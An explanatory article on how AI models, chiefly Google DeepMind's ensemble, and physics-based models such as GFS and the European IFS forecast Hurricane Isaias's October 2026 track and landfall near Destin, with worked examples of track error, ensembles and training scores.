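# Forecasts of Hurricane Isaias's path in October 2026: the Google DeepMind model and the physics-based models

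## Hurricane Isaias and how a storm's path is forecast

Hurricane Isaias crossed the Gulf of Mexico from south to north in October 2026 and came ashore near Destin, in the western Florida Panhandle, as a Category 2 storm. Physics-based models, which compute the weather by solving equations for the motion, heat and moisture of the air, at first predicted landfall near Louisiana or coastal Mississippi. AI models are neural networks trained on past weather to predict how the atmosphere changes. According to the meteorologist Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, they predicted landfall near coastal Alabama or the Florida Panhandle, and Google DeepMind's model came closest to the actual location.

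### The storm from 6 to 10 October

For about two weeks, forecasters had seen a chance of a storm forming over the southern Gulf, where the sea surface was the warmest on record, according to Davis (2026) in *Rapid Reaction*, an account from North Carolina's State Climate Office. The season had been quiet until then. El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, had strengthened wind shear over the Atlantic. Wind shear is the change of wind with height, and strong shear tilts a young storm and pulls it apart. No Atlantic season since the satellite era began in 1966 had gone so late without a hurricane, according to Atienza (2026) in *Hurricane Isaias rapidly intensifies, evacuation orders expand across Gulf cities*.

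The National Hurricane Center (NHC), the US agency in Miami that issues the official forecasts for Atlantic hurricanes, issued its first advisory on the storm, *Tropical Depression Nine Advisory Number 1* (2026), on the afternoon of 6 October. A tropical depression is the weakest grade of tropical cyclone. This one had winds of 35 mph and was in the southwestern Gulf, about 630 miles southwest of the mouth of the Mississippi River, moving east at 5 mph. By early the next morning its winds had reached 40 mph, strong enough for it to be named, and the NHC first called it Isaias in *Tropical Storm Isaias Advisory Number 3* (2026).

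Isaias then strengthened very fast. Late on 7 October an Air Force Reserve crew dropped an instrument package into the storm and measured an average wind of 76 knots (87 mph) through a 150-metre layer of air. A hurricane must have surface winds of at least 74 mph. The National Hurricane Center (NHC) upgraded Isaias to a hurricane at 0330 UTC on 8 October because of that reading, according to its *Hurricane Isaias Discussion Number 7* (2026). Its regular advisory half an hour earlier had still listed Isaias as a tropical storm. Atienza puts the rise in wind speed at 40 mph in six hours.

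Weather services use Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), which in October is five hours ahead of Central time, the local time in Destin, and four hours ahead of Eastern time. This causes some confusion over dates. Davis writes that Isaias became a hurricane on Thursday 8 October, which is correct in UTC, but it was still 10:30 on Wednesday night on the Gulf coast. Isaias made landfall on 9 October local time in Florida, which was 10 October in UTC.

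| UTC | Central time | Event | Top sustained winds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 Oct, 2100 | 6 Oct, 4 p.m. | Tropical depression forms | 35 mph |
| 7 Oct, 0900 | 7 Oct, 4 a.m. | NHC names Tropical Storm Isaias | 40 mph |
| 8 Oct, 0330 | 7 Oct, 10:30 p.m. | NHC upgrades Isaias to a hurricane | 74 mph or more |
| 9 Oct, 1220 | 9 Oct, 7:20 a.m. | NHC reports a major hurricane (Category 3) | 120 mph |
| 10 Oct, 0130 | 9 Oct, 8:30 p.m. | Landfall near Destin (Category 2) | 105 mph |

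Isaias reached its peak strength on the last morning before landfall. The National Hurricane Center's 7:20 a.m. *Hurricane Isaias Tropical Cyclone Update* (2026) placed the centre 240 miles south of Pensacola, with winds well above the 111 mph at which Category 3 begins. *Isaias a Major Hurricane, Poised to Strike the Northern Gulf Coast* (Lowry, 2026), published that day, described the storm passing over an eddy of deep, very warm water that had broken away from the Loop Current, the main warm current of the Gulf. Meteorologists expected rising wind shear to weaken Isaias before it reached land, and it did lose some strength.

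Landfall is the moment when the centre of a storm crosses the coastline. Forecasters used radar data to time Isaias's landfall at around 8:30 p.m. Central time (9:30 p.m. Eastern), according to the evening edition of the *Hurricane Isaias Tropical Cyclone Update* (2026) from the National Hurricane Center (NHC). They put the storm's winds at 105 mph, its central pressure at 971 millibars, and its centre at 30.4° north, 86.5° west, moving just east of due north at 19 mph. A gauge to the east, at Panama City Beach, had recently measured water 5.6 feet above the usual level of the higher daily tide. These figures were issued that night, and NHC usually revisits them in a report some months after a storm. The remnants of Isaias continued north over Tennessee.

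### The coast between Louisiana and Destin

The Gulf coast runs roughly east to west from Mississippi to the Florida Panhandle, so a storm from the south meets it almost head-on. Southeastern Louisiana is an exception because the Mississippi delta sticks out into the Gulf. The distances below are in a straight line from the landfall point. NHC gave the distance to Pensacola, and the others are rough figures from map coordinates.

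| Place | Distance from the landfall point |
|---|---|
| Pensacola, Florida | 40 miles (35 nautical miles) |
| Mobile, Alabama | 95 miles (80 nautical miles) |
| Biloxi, on the Mississippi coast | 145 miles (125 nautical miles) |
| Mouth of the Mississippi River, southeastern Louisiana | 190 miles (165 nautical miles) |

All four places lie to the west. Pensacola is about 50 miles from Mobile, and Mobile is about 55 miles from Biloxi. The river mouth is another 100 miles from Biloxi, nearly all of it southward.

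Accounts differ slightly on where the physics-based models predicted landfall. Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, a report for the US radio network NPR, names southeastern Louisiana, and Lowry names Louisiana or coastal Mississippi. On this map, those forecasts missed by between 145 and 190 miles. The official forecasters' initial projections had the centre coming ashore anywhere from eastern Louisiana to the western Florida Panhandle, a range that included every place in the table, as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Tropical Storm Isaias forecast to become a hurricane* (2026).

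Distances like these determine who has to leave home. By the morning of 8 October the hurricane warning covered about 200 miles of coast, from Ocean Springs, next to Biloxi, to the far side of Bay County, Florida. Evacuation orders cover much smaller areas. Atienza lists the west end of Dauphin Island in Alabama and two zones of Okaloosa County, where Destin is. Officials in both places need to know where along those 200 miles the centre will cross the coast.

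### What steers a hurricane

A hurricane moves mostly because the surrounding air, through a depth of several miles, carries it along. Forecasting its path therefore mostly means forecasting the winds around it.

The National Hurricane Center forecaster on duty early on 8 October described the two features of the atmosphere that mattered most for Isaias. One was a ridge, an elongated area of high pressure, centred east of the Bahamas and growing westward. Air circulates clockwise around high pressure in the northern hemisphere, so the wind blew from the south over the eastern Gulf, on the ridge's western side. The other was a trough, an elongated area of low pressure, which lay across the northern Gulf coast. A new disturbance coming down from the Rocky Mountains would deepen the trough over east Texas, and air also flows northward on the eastern side of a trough. Isaias was still heading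 east-northeast, but the ridge and the trough would together turn it northeast and then north over the next day or two.

Forecasts largely agreed that the storm would turn towards the northern Gulf coast, but they differed on where and when it would arrive. A small difference in the turn is enough to change both. At 0900 UTC on 8 October, Isaias was moving at 8 knots on a heading of 60 degrees, which is 30 degrees north of due east. Twelve more hours at that speed and heading would have carried the centre about 95 miles further east, roughly the distance from Mobile to Destin. Storms turn gradually, so this is only a rough estimate. Still, two forecasts with the same ridge and trough could bring the storm ashore in different states if they differed by half a day on when it would turn north.

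### Model runs, forecast cycles and ensembles

A model run is one complete calculation that starts from an estimate of the whole atmosphere at a set hour. A weather centre assembles this estimate from satellite, aircraft, balloon and ground station observations. The model uses it to calculate the state of the atmosphere a little later, then uses that result to calculate the next state, and so on for several days ahead. A tracking program finds the storm's centre in each state, and the line through those centres is the track forecast. AI and physics-based models both need the starting estimate, but they calculate each new state differently.

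Weather centres repeat this on a fixed timetable, with the main forecast cycles starting at 0000, 0600, 1200 and 1800 UTC. NHC also issues a full forecast every six hours while a storm is active. A model's forecast can change considerably from one run to the next as new observations come in. Michael Brennan, the director of NHC, told Meszaros that continuity is one thing a human forecaster adds, because the official track should not swing back and forth with every run.

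A single run gives one track but doesn't show how much to trust it. The starting estimate always contains small errors, which grow as the run goes on. Forecast centres therefore make many slightly different forecasts for the same period, called members, which together form an ensemble. The situation is probably predictable if the members stay close together for three days, but not if they spread out from Louisiana to Florida. Ensembles vary a lot in size. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) shows tracks from an experimental DeepMind ensemble with 64 members, and on the morning of landfall Lowry was using a DeepMind ensemble with 1,000.

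Forecasters often reduce an ensemble to its mean, the average position of the storm across all members at each hour. The mean is usually more accurate than a single run because averaging cancels many of the members' individual errors. But if half the members take the storm to Louisiana and half to Florida, the mean puts it in Alabama, where no member did. Averaging also cannot remove an error that all the members share. In that case, the members may agree closely on the wrong position, which can make the forecast look more reliable than it is.

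### Lead time and track error

Lead time is the number of hours between the issue of a forecast and the time it is for. Errors grow with lead time, so a figure for a model's accuracy means little without it. NHC counts from the start of the cycle, not from publication. For example, in the discussion NHC published at 0900 UTC on 8 October, the position labelled "12H" is for 1800 UTC, nine hours later, because the cycle began at 0600.

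Track error is the distance between the forecast position of a storm's centre and its actual position at the same time. Meteorologists usually give it in nautical miles (one nautical mile is 1.15 ordinary miles, and a knot is one nautical mile per hour). They often split it into cross-track error, which is how far the forecast position was to the side of the storm's path, and along-track error, which is how far ahead of the storm or behind it the forecast position was along that path.

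Take an invented storm that is moving due north at 15 knots. Yesterday's forecast put its centre at a certain point at 6 p.m. today. When 6 p.m. comes, the real centre is 40 nautical miles east and 30 nautical miles north of that point. Since the two parts meet at a right angle, Pythagoras gives the track error:

√(40² + 30²) = 50 nautical miles

The forecast position was 40 nautical miles too far west (the cross-track error) and 30 nautical miles behind the storm (the along-track error). At 15 knots, the storm covers 30 nautical miles in two hours, so the forecast was two hours late.

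When a storm moves north towards an east-west coast, cross-track error changes where the forecast puts landfall, and along-track error changes when. Isaias approached the coast this way, but two days before landfall it was heading east-northeast, so a forecast that moved it too slowly also put its centre too far west. If the forecast storm then turned north on schedule, it stayed too far west, and the timing error became a cross-track error. By 8 October the National Hurricane Center forecaster was describing the gap between the models as "across-track differences", with the physics-based tracks to the west and the AI tracks to the east.

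Errors in the place and time of landfall compare the forecast and actual coastline crossings, which may happen many hours apart, whereas track error compares two positions at the same moment. The mouth of the Mississippi is nearly 100 miles further south than Destin, on the Florida Panhandle, so a storm moving north at 15 mph would reach it more than six hours before it could reach the Panhandle. If a forecast has the storm moving too slowly, a landfall at the delta instead of the Panhandle can therefore offset part of the delay.

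### Early and late guidance

Forecasters call a model's output "guidance." Work on the official forecast for 0900 UTC begins at about 0600. A large physics-based model that starts from the 0600 observations must wait for them to come in and then needs hours to run, so its track often appears after the official forecast has gone out. An AI model runs far faster, but it also has to wait for the estimate of the current atmosphere. NHC calls output "early guidance" if forecasters have it while they are still writing the forecast, and "late guidance" if it arrives after that.

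To avoid losing their best models this way, forecasters correct the previous run and use that. Suppose the newest complete run started at 0000 UTC and put the storm's centre 10 nautical miles too far west at 0600. Once forecasters know the storm's actual 0600 position, a program moves the forecast track 10 nautical miles east to start there. It also renumbers the hours, so the old 30-hour forecast becomes a 24-hour forecast. NHC calls the result "interpolated" and adds an "I" to the end of the model's label.

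GDMI is the Google DeepMind ensemble mean after this adjustment. On 8 October the National Hurricane Center forecaster relied on GDMI and HCCA, a weighted blend of several models that also corrects for their usual biases. He wrote that these two had been the agency's best guidance on storm tracks that year.

The adjustment corrects the starting position, but an early version still relies on observations that are six hours old or more. If the model had the ridge or the trough in the wrong place, moving the whole track sideways will not correct that error. A late version starts from newer observations, which gives it an unfair advantage in any comparison with an early one. NHC therefore concentrates on early versions when it compares models with its own forecasts, because those are the tracks its forecasters could have used.

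## The physics-based forecast: a slower storm heading for Louisiana or Mississippi

Hurricane forecasters rely mainly on two global physics-based models. The US National Weather Service runs the Global Forecast System (GFS), and the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), often called the Euro. Each organization also runs an ensemble version of its model, called GEFS in the United States and IFS ENS in Europe. The two organizations wrote their models separately, but both models follow the same steps.

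### Estimating the present state of the atmosphere

A model needs a starting value for temperature, pressure, humidity and wind at every point on its grid. Observations alone cannot provide all these values. Most weather balloons go up over land, much of the ocean has no instruments at the surface, and most satellite instruments measure radiation, from which temperature and humidity have to be worked out. Both centres therefore take a forecast a few hours long from an earlier run and correct it with the latest observations. Meteorologists call this process data assimilation and the corrected state the analysis.

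The size of each correction depends on how reliable the observation is compared with the short forecast. Suppose the short forecast gives a wind of 10 knots at some point, with a typical error of 2 knots, and an aircraft measures 15 knots there, with a typical error of 1 knot. The best estimate is then:

10 + (15 − 10) × 2² / (2² + 1²) = 14 knots

The result is closer to the aircraft's figure because the aircraft is more accurate. The real calculation adjusts many millions of values together, and a single observation also changes the values around it.

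A storm that is just forming is hard to forecast because it is broad and weak and few instruments are near it. On 5 October, the day before Isaias became a tropical depression, *The System is Down* (Truchelut, 2026) described a very broad area of low pressure in the southwestern Gulf. Surface winds suggested a weak centre somewhere north of Veracruz, and the thunderstorms were farther south than most models had predicted. An analysis could easily have put the centre dozens of miles from where the storm eventually organised.

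### Solving the equations on a grid

The program then calculates how each value will change. Newton's second law, applied to air, gives the changes in wind speed and direction caused by pressure differences, gravity, friction and the Earth's rotation. Other equations describe changes in mass, heat and water, and the gas law relates pressure to temperature and density. Nobody can solve these equations exactly for the real atmosphere, so the program calculates the current rate of change at each grid point, uses it to estimate the values a few minutes later, and repeats the process from there.

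For example, if the air gets 1 °C colder for every 100 km to the west and the wind blows from the west at 36 km/h, then in ten minutes the wind brings in air from 6 km away and the temperature falls by 0.06 °C. The program also adds the effects of sunlight, condensation and rising or sinking air. A five-day forecast takes 720 of these ten-minute steps.

In the model, a hurricane is a patch of low pressure with strong winds around it. The equations contain no special rule for where hurricanes go, so the storm's path depends on how well the model forecasts the surrounding winds and reproduces the storm itself.

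| Model | Distance between grid points | Layers of atmosphere | Forecasts in each full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GFS | about 13 km | 127 | 1 |
| GEFS | about 25 km | 64 | 31 |
| ECMWF model (IFS) | about 9 km | 137 | 1 |
| IFS ENS | about 9 km | 137 | 51 |

These figures are for GFS version 16, which the weather service introduced in 2021; GEFS version 12, from 2020; and the European model since its June 2023 upgrade. Later upgrades may change the figures.

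### Processes smaller than a grid cell

Many important processes are too small for these grids. The rising air in a thunderstorm is often only a few kilometres wide, so it fits between the grid points, and the program has to estimate its average effect from the values at those points. It checks whether the air near the bottom of a column is warm and moist enough to rise, estimates how much would rise and how much rain would fall, and adds the resulting heat to the column. Meteorologists call this kind of estimate a parametrisation. Models also have parametrisations for turbulence, cloud droplets and the drag of the sea surface on the wind.

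Scientists build these formulas partly from theory and partly by fitting them to observations, so even a physics-based model is partly empirical. The approximations matter a lot in a hurricane because heat from the thunderstorms around the centre lowers the pressure there and drives the winds. If the formulas give too little heat, or put it too far from the centre, the storm in the model will strengthen too slowly.

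Global models also tend to make strong hurricanes too weak and too broad because their grids are coarse. As a rule of thumb, a model needs at least six grid points across a feature to reproduce it well, which for the GFS means about 80 km. The eye of a hurricane is usually smaller than that.

For this reason the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) also runs a regional hurricane model, HAFS, with grid points about 2 km apart near the storm. HAFS uses the same kind of physics but can reproduce a much stronger hurricane. On the morning of 9 October, according to Lowry, one version of HAFS predicted that Isaias's winds would reach 140 mph early that afternoon. The National Hurricane Center (NHC) had reported winds of 120 mph that morning. So by the last day, at least one physics-based model was making Isaias too strong.

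### How the centres make their ensembles

GEFS consists of one run that starts from the best estimate of the atmosphere's current state and 30 that start from slightly altered versions of it. The weather service takes the alterations from a set of short forecasts that it runs continually for data assimilation. Where those short forecasts disagree, the current state is uncertain, and the 30 starting states differ more.

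ECMWF makes one unaltered run and 50 altered ones. To create the alterations, it repeats data assimilation several times with small random changes to the observations, which gives a range of plausible analyses. It also calculates which small changes would grow fastest over the next two days and includes those, because most small errors die out or stay small but a few can change the whole forecast.

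Both centres also make random changes during the run, mainly to the effects of the parametrisations, because the formulas are uncertain too. But these changes vary the results around the model's usual behaviour, so if a model is generally too slow to strengthen young storms, most of its members will probably be too slow as well.

### The shared forecast: weaker, slower and farther west

The physics-based and AI ensembles both indicated that a storm might form, but they disagreed about what would happen next. On 30 September, six days before the depression formed, *Eyes shift to southern Gulf of Mexico for next potential storm* (McNoldy, 2026) reported that both kinds of ensemble gave a decent chance of something forming in the southern Gulf in seven to ten days.

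By 5 October the European and DeepMind ensembles had diverged. Truchelut compared where each placed the storm's centre early on Saturday 10 October, and described a "slower/weaker Euro" and a faster, stronger DeepMind. He saw growing support for a storm among the physics-based models too, but the AI models forecast a much stronger peak and an earlier arrival at the coast.

The GFS also predicted that the storm would form later than it did. Its run on the morning of 5 October had the storm forming near the Yucatán Peninsula around Thursday 8 October, according to *Eyes on the Gulf for Potential Tropical Development* (Hernandez, 2026), a report for the weather channel WeatherNation. The depression formed on Tuesday, and by Thursday Isaias was a hurricane. Hernandez judged the forecast date by eye from a pressure map, so the two-day error is approximate. The GFS and European forecasts were similar,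 but Hernandez noted that the GFS made the storm somewhat stronger.

Lowry said after landfall that the physics-based models had forecast a weaker, slower storm that would come ashore closer to Louisiana or coastal Mississippi. Both ensembles also predicted that it would arrive at least a day late.

The regional hurricane models were less far off by the evening of 7 October. In *Tropical Storm Isaias appears destined for somewhere near the Florida Panhandle*, the meteorologist Lanza (2026) wrote that most of the "tropical models" had Isaias peaking as a Category 1 or 2 hurricane, a little weaker than in Google's forecast. The weaker forecasts were again farther west, favouring a landfall between Biloxi and Destin, while Google's model favoured the coast from Mobile Bay to Panama City. Lanza did not name the models, but forecasters normally use "tropical models" for regional models such as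 HAFS.

### The winds over the Gulf

At the start of the week, the winds steering the storm were weak. Truchelut expected it to move slowly until a strengthening ridge east of Florida and a trough over the Southern Plains began to draw it north by Friday. NHC described the same ridge and trough three days later.

The table shows how much the National Hurricane Center expected this pattern to change the storm's motion in its forecast from early on 8 October. It gives the average heading and speed between forecast positions, calculated from their coordinates. A heading of 0 degrees is due north and 90 degrees is due east.

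| Period (UTC) | Heading | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 Oct, 0900 to 1800 | 51° | 9 knots |
| 8 Oct, 1800 to 9 Oct, 0600 | 37° | 11 knots |
| 9 Oct, 0600 to 1800 | 20° | 13 knots |
| 9 Oct, 1800 to 10 Oct, 0600 | 0° | 13 knots |
| 10 Oct, 0600 to 1800 | 344° | 14 knots |

In this forecast Isaias made most of its eastward progress on the first day, before the southerly wind became dominant. It then headed straight north and, once inland, turned slightly west. The National Hurricane Center forecaster explained that the storm would make this last turn because the trough to the west would capture it and help to form a cutoff low over the Tennessee Valley. A cutoff low is an area of low pressure that has separated from the main westerly winds. Air circulates anticlockwise around it, so a storm on its eastern side moves north and then curves west.

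The real storm was faster than this forecast. Isaias came ashore moving at 19 mph, about 17 knots.

### How strength and speed affect the path

A storm moves roughly with the average wind through the layer of air its circulation fills. Meteorologists often measure height by air pressure, which falls from about 1,000 millibars at the sea surface to 850 at 1.5 km, 500 at 5.5 km and 200 at 12 km. A weak storm may have an organised circulation only in the lower part of this range, so the lower winds steer it. A strong hurricane extends much higher, so the upper winds affect its path more. If the wind changes with height, a weak storm and a strong one at the same place will move differently.

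The National Hurricane Center estimated westerly wind shear of around 20 knots over Isaias early on 8 October. Forecasters usually measure shear between 850 and 200 millibars, so the upper wind blew towards the east about 20 knots faster than the lower wind. A deeper storm would therefore have moved east faster.

A rough calculation gives the size of the effect. Assume that the wind changes evenly with pressure, and compare a storm that reaches 200 millibars with one that reaches only 500. The average level of the deep storm is 525 millibars and that of the shallow storm is 675. Their extra eastward speeds, compared with the wind at 850 millibars, are:

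Deep storm: 20 × (850 − 525) / (850 − 200) = 10 knots

Shallow storm: 20 × (850 − 675) / (850 − 200) ≈ 5.4 knots

The difference is 4.6 knots, or about 110 nautical miles in 24 hours, which is most of the distance from Destin to Biloxi. This figure is only illustrative, because real winds do not change so evenly and a hurricane also drifts slightly relative to the air around it. Still, it shows that an error in the storm's depth could move the forecast landfall from Florida to Mississippi.

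Isaias's circulation was still becoming vertically aligned at this time. The National Hurricane Center reported that aircraft radar showed it leaning northward with height, probably because of the shear, but less than on the previous day's flight. A model that kept the storm tilted or shallow for another day would have moved it with the wrong winds on the day when it should have moved farthest east.

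Speed also matters because the winds were changing. A slower storm would have turned north from a point farther west and stayed over the Gulf longer. In the NHC forecast, the trough pulled Isaias about 45 nautical miles west in the twelve hours after 0600 UTC on 10 October, when the storm was already inland. A storm a day behind that forecast would still have been over water, so the same pull could have shifted its landfall west.

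A delay could also weaken the storm. NHC expected shear to reach 40 to 50 knots in the last 12 to 24 hours before landfall. Truchelut had warned on 5 October that upper winds over the northern Gulf would be hostile all week, and that the storm could become stronger the longer it stayed in the far south. A model that moved the storm north too early, or left it near the coast too long, would have put it in stronger shear. The shear would have made the storm weaker and shallower, so the lower winds would have steered it even more.

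All these links are general theory applied to Isaias. In theory, a single error could make a forecast too weak, too slow and too far west, but that error could have come at any point in the chain. The models may have strengthened the storm too slowly and therefore steered it wrongly. They may equally have started it in the wrong place, or misforecast the ridge or the trough, and made the storm too weak as a result.

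### What forecasters said about the cause

No one seems to have published an explanation for the error yet. In its 8 October discussion, the NHC reported that the physics-based models' forecast tracks were west of the AI models' tracks, but it gave no reason. A week after landfall, Lowry described what the physics-based models got wrong but not why.

EconoTimes' *NHC Shifts Isaias Forecast East as AI Models Point Farther East* (2026) reports that NHC linked the stronger and faster forecasts on 7 October to the eastern side of the range of models. This fits the theory that a weaker storm would take a more westward path, but the account is second-hand and describes only a correlation among the forecasts. The same correlation would appear if the westward path weakened the storm.

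Meteorologists said more about why Isaias became so strong. In *Tropical Depression 9 likely to threaten the central or eastern Gulf Coast* (Lanza, 2026), published on 6 October, Lanza wrote that strong shear near the coast and dry air from Texas and Louisiana could weaken the storm. But it would also cross some of the most heat-rich water in the Gulf, and shear from the southwest can sometimes help a late-season storm by carrying away the air that flows out of its top. On the morning of landfall, Lowry wrote that the main difficulty had been judging when the upper winds would stop the strengthening, and that they had not yet done so. That afternoon, Isaias still had winds of 115 mph in an estimated 30 to 40 knots of shear, according to *Isaias clinging to major hurricane intensity approaching the Gulf Coast* (Lanza, 2026).

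A model in which shear damaged the storm too quickly would have made the storm too weak, and probably too slow and too far west. This is a plausible explanation for the western forecasts, but none of these meteorologists offered it.

A bad starting analysis does not seem enough to explain the physics-based models' errors. ECMWF's AI and physics-based ensembles both start from the centre's own analyses, yet the AI ensemble forecast the path of Isaias much better. The US weather service's AI ensemble also relies on that service's analyses, and it beat its physics-based counterpart. Poor observations of the young storm may have contributed to the errors, but something in the later calculation must have caused the gap between the AI and physics-based forecasts.

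The other is that the grid was too coarse. The AI ensembles use grid points roughly 30 km apart, farther apart than in the physics-based ensembles, but this doesn't rule out the grid as a cause. An AI model learns from the paths of past storms, so it can learn to move a storm correctly even if the storm looks too weak on its grid. A physics-based model moves the storm it has simulated, so if that storm is too shallow, the model will carry it with the winds lower in the atmosphere.

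Researchers could test these ideas by rerunning the GFS or the European model with a stronger storm at the start to see whether the track moved east. They could also keep the storm as it was and replace the surrounding winds with the ones that actually occurred. It would take less computing to compare the members of each ensemble that forecast a track to Florida with those that forecast one to Louisiana, and find out when the tracks separated and whether the storms differed first in strength or position.

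### The case for trusting these models before landfall

On 5 or 6 October there were good reasons to take the western forecast seriously. The equations in the physics-based models hold in any weather, including weather nobody has recorded before. An AI model trained on past weather has few or no examples of extreme conditions and might forecast them badly. This argument is weaker for the physics-based models' parametrisations, which scientists have also fitted to past weather.

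Meteorologists can also examine why a physics-based model made its forecast. If the GFS predicts that a storm will reach Louisiana, they can check whether the ridge and trough in the forecast make sense, and researchers can change one process and run the model again. Some AI models also produce weather maps, but it is much harder to find out why the network produced them. McNoldy told Meszaros that this makes meteorologists "a little uncomfortable", because they like to know why a forecast is right.

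The ECMWF and US weather service models both showed a weaker and slower storm. The two centres use different programs, grids and methods of data assimilation, so a programming mistake at one would not appear at the other. But they use mostly the same satellites, balloons and aircraft, their grids are both too coarse for the core of a hurricane, and their scientists work from the same research on clouds and turbulence. Their agreement over Isaias was therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two fully independent forecasts would have been.

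These models had a long record, and ECMWF has issued regular forecasts since 1979. In October 2012, its model showed about a week ahead that Hurricane Sandy would turn west into the US coast, while the GFS still forecast that the storm would head out to sea. Between 1990 and the early 2020s, before AI models came into use, NHC cut its average error for three-day track forecasts by more than half, mostly because physics-based models and the observations they start from had improved. Few forecasters would have dropped such models over one disagreement with a system that had come into use only the year before.

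But forecasters could also consider how the models had performed on earlier storms. The GFS had made large errors in 2025, and by October 2026 the DeepMind model had been among NHC's best guides to storm tracks for most of a season. A long record shows that a method is sound, but recent results are more relevant to which of two models is better now. NHC could act on those results without discarding the physics-based models, because HCCA, one of the two aids it relied on most for Isaias, includes physics-based forecasts in its blend.

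## The Google DeepMind forecast: a faster storm heading for the Florida Panhandle

The Google DeepMind model forecast a stronger Isaias that would cross the Gulf faster and come ashore farther east, in the western Florida Panhandle. The model is a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Its developers trained it by having it predict past weather over and over, changing the weights slightly each time to reduce the errors.

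Two papers describe the design. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) presented a general weather model called a functional generative network. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) described WeatherNext Cyclones, a version that also forecasts the position, strength and size of tropical cyclones.

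### The weather and storm records used in training

Most of the training data come from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, known as a reanalysis. ECMWF runs data assimilation on old observations with one fixed version of its physics-based model, which gives a complete map of the atmosphere for every hour. The DeepMind team used maps from 1979 to January 2018 at six-hour intervals, about 57,000 in all.

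Each map has grid points a quarter of a degree apart, or about 28 km at the equator. Every point has values for temperature, humidity, the wind in three directions and the height of the pressure surface, at 13 levels of the atmosphere. Each point also has six surface values, including sea-level pressure and sea temperature. That makes 84 numbers at each of about a million points, or 87 million numbers per map.

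ERA5 is not available quickly enough for live forecasting, and its maps differ slightly from the ones ECMWF makes in real time. The developers therefore trained the model further on a smaller set of maps, the real-time analyses ECMWF had used to start its forecasts since 2016. The live model starts from the same kind of map.

They also used IBTrACS, an international archive of tropical cyclones. It covers nearly 5,000 storms, according to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026). A map with points 28 km apart misses the strongest winds near a hurricane's centre, so a network trained on such maps alone learns to forecast hurricanes that are too weak. ECMWF's own AI model had this problem in 2025. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that its track forecasts were very good but its strength forecasts showed no skill, largely because it relied on ERA5.

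### One step of six hours

The network takes two weather maps, one for the present and one for six hours earlier, and calculates the map for six hours from now. The two maps together show how the weather is changing. The network also receives the height of the land, the outline of the coasts, the time of day and the time of year. The program then feeds the new map back in and repeats the step. A five-day forecast takes 20 steps, compared with 720 for a physics-based model that moves forward ten minutes at a time.

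In each step, the first part of the network transfers the information from the grid to a coarser mesh of about 41,000 points, spread almost evenly over the globe. Each of the 24 layers in the middle part then updates the values at every mesh point using the values at the points around it, so a trough over Texas can affect the result over the Gulf. The last part transfers the result back to the grid.

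The network has about 180 million weights. No rule in it requires the total mass of air to stay constant or the wind to obey Newton's second law. It follows these laws only as far as it has learned them from the maps. But it can produce a 15-day forecast in about a minute on one of Google's specialised chips.

### How random numbers produce different members

A network without randomness would give the same forecast every time, so the DeepMind team makes the members of its ensemble differ in two ways.

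Google DeepMind trained four networks separately on the same data, each from different random starting weights. The resulting networks differ slightly, and the differences between their forecasts give some idea of what the data leave uncertain. Each ensemble member uses one of the four networks for its whole forecast.

The program also draws 32 random numbers at every step and feeds them into layers throughout the network, where they slightly change the calculation. Alet and colleagues write this in their 2025 paper as:

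θ = θ* + Δ · ε

Here θ* is the network's average weights, ε is the 32 random numbers, and Δ is a table of values that converts those numbers into changes to the weights. The network learns both θ* and Δ in training, and so learns how much its forecasts should vary and in what way. The same random numbers may hardly change the forecast in a stable situation but shift a storm's predicted position by many miles in an uncertain one.

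All the DeepMind members start from the same pair of maps, while the members of GEFS and the European physics-based ensemble start from different conditions. If ECMWF's analysis misplaced the young Isaias, every DeepMind member began with that error, and only the random changes during the run could allow for it.

### The training score

To train the network, the developers need a score for how good an ensemble is. They use the fair continuous ranked probability score (fair CRPS). For one quantity at one place, with N members x₁ to x_N and an actual value y, it is:

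fair CRPS = (1/N) Σ |xₙ − y| − [1 / (2N(N − 1))] Σ |xₙ − xₘ|

The first sum adds up the members' distances from the actual value. The second adds up the distances between the members, counting each pair twice. Lower scores are better. In training, the program makes only two members at a time, so the formula becomes:

½ (|x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y|) − ½ |x₁ − x₂|

The score is zero if the actual value lies between the two members. Otherwise, it is the distance from the actual value to the nearer member. If the actual wind is 20 knots, members of 16 and 26 knots score 0, while members of 26 and 30 knots score 6.

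Putting its two members very far apart does not guarantee a network a score of zero. Both members come from the same calculation with separate random numbers, so the network cannot ensure that one falls on each side of the truth. Suppose the wind is equally likely to turn out as 10 or 30 knots. A network that always forecasts 20 scores 10 every time. One that forecasts 10 or 30 at random scores 20 when both members have the same wrong value, which happens a quarter of the time, and 0 otherwise, for an average of 5. If the wind is always 20, however, the random network still averages 5 and the steady one scores 0. The best average score comes from a spread that matches the real uncertainty.

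A network trained only to reduce its squared error would forecast 20 knots in both cases, because 20 is the average. For a storm that may go to Louisiana or Florida, this training favours a blurred forecast between the two.

The program averages the score over all quantities, heights and places on the map, then adjusts the weights to reduce that average. It repeats this hundreds of thousands of times. Near the end of training, the network forecasts from its own output for up to eight steps, or two days, so that it learns to limit the errors that build up during a forecast.

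This score judges each point separately, so an ensemble could score well by having the right range of winds at every point, even if it combined them into impossible maps. An anonymous referee raised this problem in the *Peer Review File* (2026), which *Nature* published with the paper. According to the developers, this doesn't happen much because the same 32 random numbers act everywhere at once. A change that strengthens the ridge at one point also changes the points around it in a consistent way.

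They present this as a likely reason, not a proof, but they tested the result by scoring the average and highest values over areas from 120 km to more than 3,800 km wide. Those values come out right only if neighbouring points vary together. WeatherNext Cyclones beat GenCast, Google's earlier AI ensemble, in every comparison of averages and in 99% of the comparisons of highest values.

### How the program reads out a storm's position and strength

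Besides the weather map, WeatherNext Cyclones gives the chance that a tropical cyclone's centre is at each grid point. It also gives the maximum wind, central pressure and extent of strong winds that a cyclone centred there would have.

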